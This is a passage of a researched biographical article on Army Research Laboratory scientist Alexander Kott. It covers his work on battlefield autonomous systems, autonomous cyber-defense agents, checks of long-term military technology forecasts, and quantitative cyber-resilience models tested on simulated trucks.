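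The panel had a mixed opinion of the computing research. It praised the realistic experiments and said they answered practical questions that universities tend to neglect. It was also impressed by ARL's guidance on releasing open-source software, which is on the same GitHub account as DShell. But it said that some projects needed more rigorous analysis and that others risked repeating existing work. It found the portfolio to be "more of a collection of results" than a program with a coherent scientific framework.

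The panel's criticism is weak evidence about Kott's leadership, because the panel was judging projects rather than managers and visited at least seven months after Schoenfeld had become chief scientist. A chief scientist helps set strategy, so some of the lack of coherence could date from Kott's tenure, but the criticism concerns the portfolio as it stood in 2024. The National Academies' *2015-2016 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* more closely matches his time as division chief and would be the better starting point for judging the division.

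### Successors and work since

Schoenfeld became chief scientist in 2023, and the Army Research Laboratory's *ARL Overview*, dated 20 February 2024, shows him in that post on a leadership chart. He retired at the end of September 2025, according to the U.S. Army retirement notice. The current chief scientist is Dimitra Stratis-Cullum, whom the laboratory's *Who We Are* lists among its leaders.

Schoenfeld had been an ST in his own field, terminal ballistics, since 2019, so his appointment as chief scientist doesn't show whether Kott gave up the cyber resilience post at the same time. The date Kott left the laboratory is unknown.

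He has kept some connection with the Army, though not necessarily a job there. On 28 April 2026 he gave the first talk in an online series from the Army's Mad Scientist Laboratory, which studies future warfare and also produces the podcast he appeared on in 2020. Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026) introduced him as ARL's former chief scientist. He discussed how the Army can prepare for "black swan" technologies, which are disruptive and hard to foresee, and how its scientists, futurists and modernization planners could work together more closely.

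Kott's only other role on record is volunteer business mentor at SCORE, where he offers advice on cyber resilience, AI, robotics and research strategy. His profile there lists him as unavailable and doesn't name a current employer.

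## Publications, editing, collaborators and professional recognition

Kott kept publishing while he managed research. By March 2020 he had co-authored or edited more than 100 technical papers and 12 books, according to the U.S. Army notice of his ST appointment. His later SCORE profile lists over 120 papers and 14 books. Both counts combine books he edited with books he helped write, and both probably come from Kott himself. Neither of these biographies nor his AIAA biography mentions a journal editorship, though short biographies often omit such work.

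His subject changed around the time he left DARPA. According to the author note from his years there, he focused on information technology for command and control, which is how commanders and their staffs direct forces. He edited *Battle of Cognition* during that period, in 2007. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Cyber Resilience*, Kott listed his subjects since 2008 as cyber resilience, the security of industrial controls and connected devices, models of cyber warfare, autonomous cyber agents and technology forecasting.

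Kott co-edited two volumes on cyber resilience. In October 2017 he and Gabrijela Dreo Rodosek, a professor at the University of the Bundeswehr, chaired a NATO workshop on the subject in Munich, and they edited its papers. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (Kott, Blakely et al., 2018), a report with 24 authors from universities, companies and government laboratories, summarizes the workshop's discussions. The second volume, *Cyber Resilience of Systems and Networks* (2018), is a 475-page introduction that Kott edited with Igor Linkov, an Army risk researcher.

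### Machines on the battlefield

Kott published "The Internet of Battle Things" with Ananthram Swami and Bruce West in the magazine *Computer* in 2016. Kott and Stump covered the subject at greater length in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019). They expected networked sensors, vehicles, munitions and software to fill the battlefield, working with soldiers and with one another while an enemy tried to deceive or destroy them. A brigade would have several orders of magnitude more connected devices than before, and a surrounding city could add millions per square kilometer.

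They thought the tightest limit at that scale might be the capacity to make sense of information rather than to transmit it. That fits the DARPA command experiments, in which officers often misjudged information they already had.

Kott and Stump considered the machine learning of 2019 far from ready for such conditions. Researchers had trained image-recognition systems on large sets of labeled pictures, usually with one main object in each. A battlefield system would have to learn from a few unlabeled examples, some of them planted by the enemy. They discussed approaches such as domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained in one setting for use in another, and meta-learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks quickly. The chapter lists requirements but includes no experiment to show that a system could meet them.

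Kott returned to command and control in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017), written with David Alberts of the Institute for Defense Analyses. They argued that commanders should divide decisions between people and machines according to what each does well. They expected machines to be better at sorting large amounts of data, comparing options and adjusting a plan quickly, and people to be better at negotiating, building trust, explaining decisions and finding unconventional solutions.

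The principle is sensible, but the article offers little evidence for this particular division. Kott and Alberts cited a 2003 paper by Kott and two colleagues to support the claim that machines would predict better. That paper was apparently about the Fort Leavenworth experiment, which tested how quickly and how well officers planned, not whether anyone's predictions came true. The division is also dated, because language models can now explain and negotiate in ordinary language, though a fluent explanation isn't necessarily a true account of how the model reached its answer.

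Kott worked with Paul Théron and the NATO group on autonomous intelligent cyber-defense agents (AICA) to protect these machines. In their reference architecture, an agent watches for hostile activity, then plans and carries out the response and recovery itself. Kott and Linkov date the architecture's second release to 2019, so the 2023 publication was probably a later version of the same document.

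Kott and Stump described how such an agent should behave. It would have to hide, because enemy malware would search for it. It could delete or quarantine software, but only on its own computer and under rules of engagement. A human could direct it whenever communications allowed. It could copy itself to another computer only in exceptional, specified cases and only within a friendly network.

That last ability resembles the "good virus", an older proposal for helpful self-spreading software that critics had dismissed. Kott and Stump replied that their agent would spread only to cooperating computers, and that most of the usual concerns don't matter in a military setting. The first reply is stronger, because military computers also hold medical and supply records, and an error in the rules for copying could do as much harm there as anywhere else. Kott and Stump acknowledged that no such agent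 existed yet.

### Checking forecasts for 2020

Much of this work depended on predicting warfare decades ahead. Kott and Perconti used 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 to test whether such predictions can be accurate.

They drew 81 statements from five sources: a novel by an Army intelligence officer, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a study by Army officers and a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon. They left out statements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or purely naval or air systems, and any that were too vague or too sensitive to judge from public information. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might appear if research went well became a statement that it would.

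Ten senior Army technologists then judged the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments, or about eight per statement. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The assessors could give partial credit between 0 and 1. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those they thought knew the field best.

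The average score was 0.76, with large differences between fields:

| Type of technology | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

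The 38 forecasts about information averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. The difference was statistically significant whether or not Kott and Perconti counted half-true forecasts as correct (p = 0.0044 if they did, 0.035 if not). An earlier study found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in other fields.

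The lowest score in the table, for weapons against visible targets, is partly due to the sample. Two of the category's nine forecasts predicted an airborne laser weapon and an airborne electromagnetic gun, while two others predicted that neither kind of weapon would be available on any ground or air platform. At most two of these four forecasts could be entirely true, so the category had little chance of a high score. This explains only a small part of the wider gap, since it affects four of the 43 physical forecasts.

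The overall score of 0.76 is harder to interpret. Kott and Perconti contrasted it with a study that found only 14% of long-term technology forecasts successful, but that study required each event to happen close to a predicted year. They used a much easier test, accepting anything that existed by 2020. Some forecasts, such as a drone carrying a laser designator, also look easy to make, and the assessment had no baseline to show how well a cautious guesser would have done.

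Other choices worked against the forecasters. Removing their caveats made them sound more confident than they were, and the assessors judged 2020 about two years early. A few of the forecasts were for 2025.

Kott and Perconti also reported that 72 of the 81 statements (89%) pointed to promising research that was still active. This figure is weaker evidence, because they made that judgment themselves and a technology can remain promising for decades without working.

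They recognized a more serious gap, since they hadn't counted the important technologies that the forecasters missed. An army could prepare for every accurate forecast and still face a weapon that nobody predicted. The study therefore supports using long-term forecasts to choose research, especially on information technology, but it can't show how well they protect against surprise.

### Measuring resilience

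Kott and Linkov worked on how to tell whether one system is more resilient than another. In 2013 they and four colleagues published a matrix that experts can use to rate a system. Its four rows cover the system's physical, informational, cognitive and social sides, and its four columns cover the ability to prepare for an attack, absorb it, recover and adapt.

By 2021 Kott and Linkov wanted a test more like the one engineers use on metal, bending a sample repeatedly and counting the cycles until it breaks. They proposed giving a system a representative job, attacking it and recording how well it carried on. They also suggested four checks for any such measure. The score should stay about the same when the test is repeated or when the mission is similar. Stronger defenses should normally raise it, and stronger attacks should lower it.

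Kott then worked on such tests with others, including Michael Weisman of ARL and Joachim Vandekerckhove, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove, 2023) treats an attack as a contest between malware and "bonware", the paper's word for everything in a system that helps it resist and recover. Bonware includes defensive software and physical features, such as a cooling system that is slow to overheat.

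Let F be the system's performance as a fraction of normal, M the effectiveness of the malware and B the effectiveness of the bonware. Performance then changes over time according to:

dF/dt = B(1 − F) − MF

Bonware restores a share of the performance the system has lost, and malware removes a share of what remains. If the effectiveness of the bonware (B) and of the malware (M) stays constant, performance settles at B/(B + M) of its normal level. If the bonware is ten times as effective as the malware, that is 10/11, or about 91%. In this model, malware that stays active always keeps performance below normal, however good the defense.

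*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the test system. The truck and its 151-kilometer course were simulated in Unity, software for making video games, but the truck's signals passed through real vehicle control units in a Toyota security test kit. The team, which included Kott, used ARL software to connect Unity to the kit and to simulate the attacks and defenses, without any actual malware.

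In an early trial, the simulated attack kept the engine's cooling fan running. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which cuts the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. The defense detected the abnormal temperature, waited to confirm that it persisted, and then reinstalled the fan controller's software. Fuel efficiency over the affected period fell by 10.76% when the attack began 283 seconds into the run and by 11.42% when it began at 619 seconds. The losses were similar, as the repeatability check requires, but two runs are very few.

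*Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (Weisman, Kott and colleagues, 2025) is the main account. Their 2023 preprint describes a much larger series of 7,200 runs, covering three trucks, five kinds of terrain, four cargo weights, and either no attack or an attack on the fan, suspension or engine controller. They ran each combination 30 times with small variations in the driving.

They measured resilience, R, by plotting the truck's performance, such as its speed or fuel efficiency, during the attack. They divided the area under that curve by the area under the curve for the same journey without an attack. An R of 1 means the attack had no effect, and an R of 0 means it stopped the truck from doing its job at all.

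R mostly behaved as the team expected. In one set of runs, heavier cargo consistently lowered R on difficult terrain but made no difference on flat roads. The fan attack generally harmed trucks with lighter loads more, and on average it did less harm than the engine attack. The team estimated B and M from the performance curves. For the engine attack on the heavy truck, B was at least ten times M, which is consistent with the modest loss of performance.

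These results show that R responds to an attack and to the conditions of a journey. However, the series varied the truck, terrain, cargo and attack but not the strength of the defense, so it did not test whether a better defense gives a higher score, the check that matters most to a designer. The team judged the results against its own expertise and common sense, and Ellis and colleagues still planned to compare the simulation with a real military vehicle.

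The estimates of B and M also need caution, because a model can fit the data well even when its estimates are wrong. In *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023), Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove tested a version of the model in which both values change steadily over time. They generated data from known values and then tried to recover those values from the data. The fitted curve followed the data well, but the estimated rate of change was about 77 times too high for malware and 124 times too high for bonware. The truck experiments used a simpler model with fewer values to estimate, so they may have avoided the problem.

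### How later researchers have used the work

*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), by Xavier Cadet, Simona Boboila and colleagues, starts from the same idea of performance over time and cites the truck experiments and Kott and Linkov's article. It departs from the area measure because it studies office networks, which have no single equivalent of speed or fuel efficiency.

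They count successful attacks on important servers instead. In their example, a payroll system, they multiply each successful attack by the harm it does to confidentiality (keeping data secret), availability (keeping services running) or integrity (keeping records accurate). They then weight the three according to the defender's priorities. They calculate the result over short periods, since a single total for the whole attack would hide the recovery. Kott and his co-authors had made a similar complaint about area measures, so they also estimated B and M.

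The newer measure suits organizations with several goals, but it depends on chosen costs and weights, so two defenders could score the same attack differently. It is therefore further from the kind of measurement Kott and Linkov wanted, which was as empirical and "physical" as possible.

The agent work has had a less direct influence. In *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025), Masike Malatji credits Kott, Théron and their colleagues with advancing the idea of autonomous defense agents. Malatji's framework helps organizations match types of agent to the tasks in a widely used US cybersecurity guide. It allows three levels of autonomy, from software that assists people to software that acts alone. AICA is based on the assumption that human help will often be out of reach, which is more reasonable for a vehicle under radio silence than for an office with a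 security team. Malatji had not yet tested the framework in a working organization.

### Honors

Kott received the Secretary of Defense Exceptional Public Service Award in October 2008, according to the U.S. Army. It may have been for his work at DARPA, which he left that year, but the Army doesn't give the reason. His SCORE profile links it more broadly to his contributions to applied AI.

Kott wrote articles for IEEE magazines, but the Army, AIAA and SCORE biographies mention no fellowship or award from IEEE, the engineering society that publishes *Computer*.
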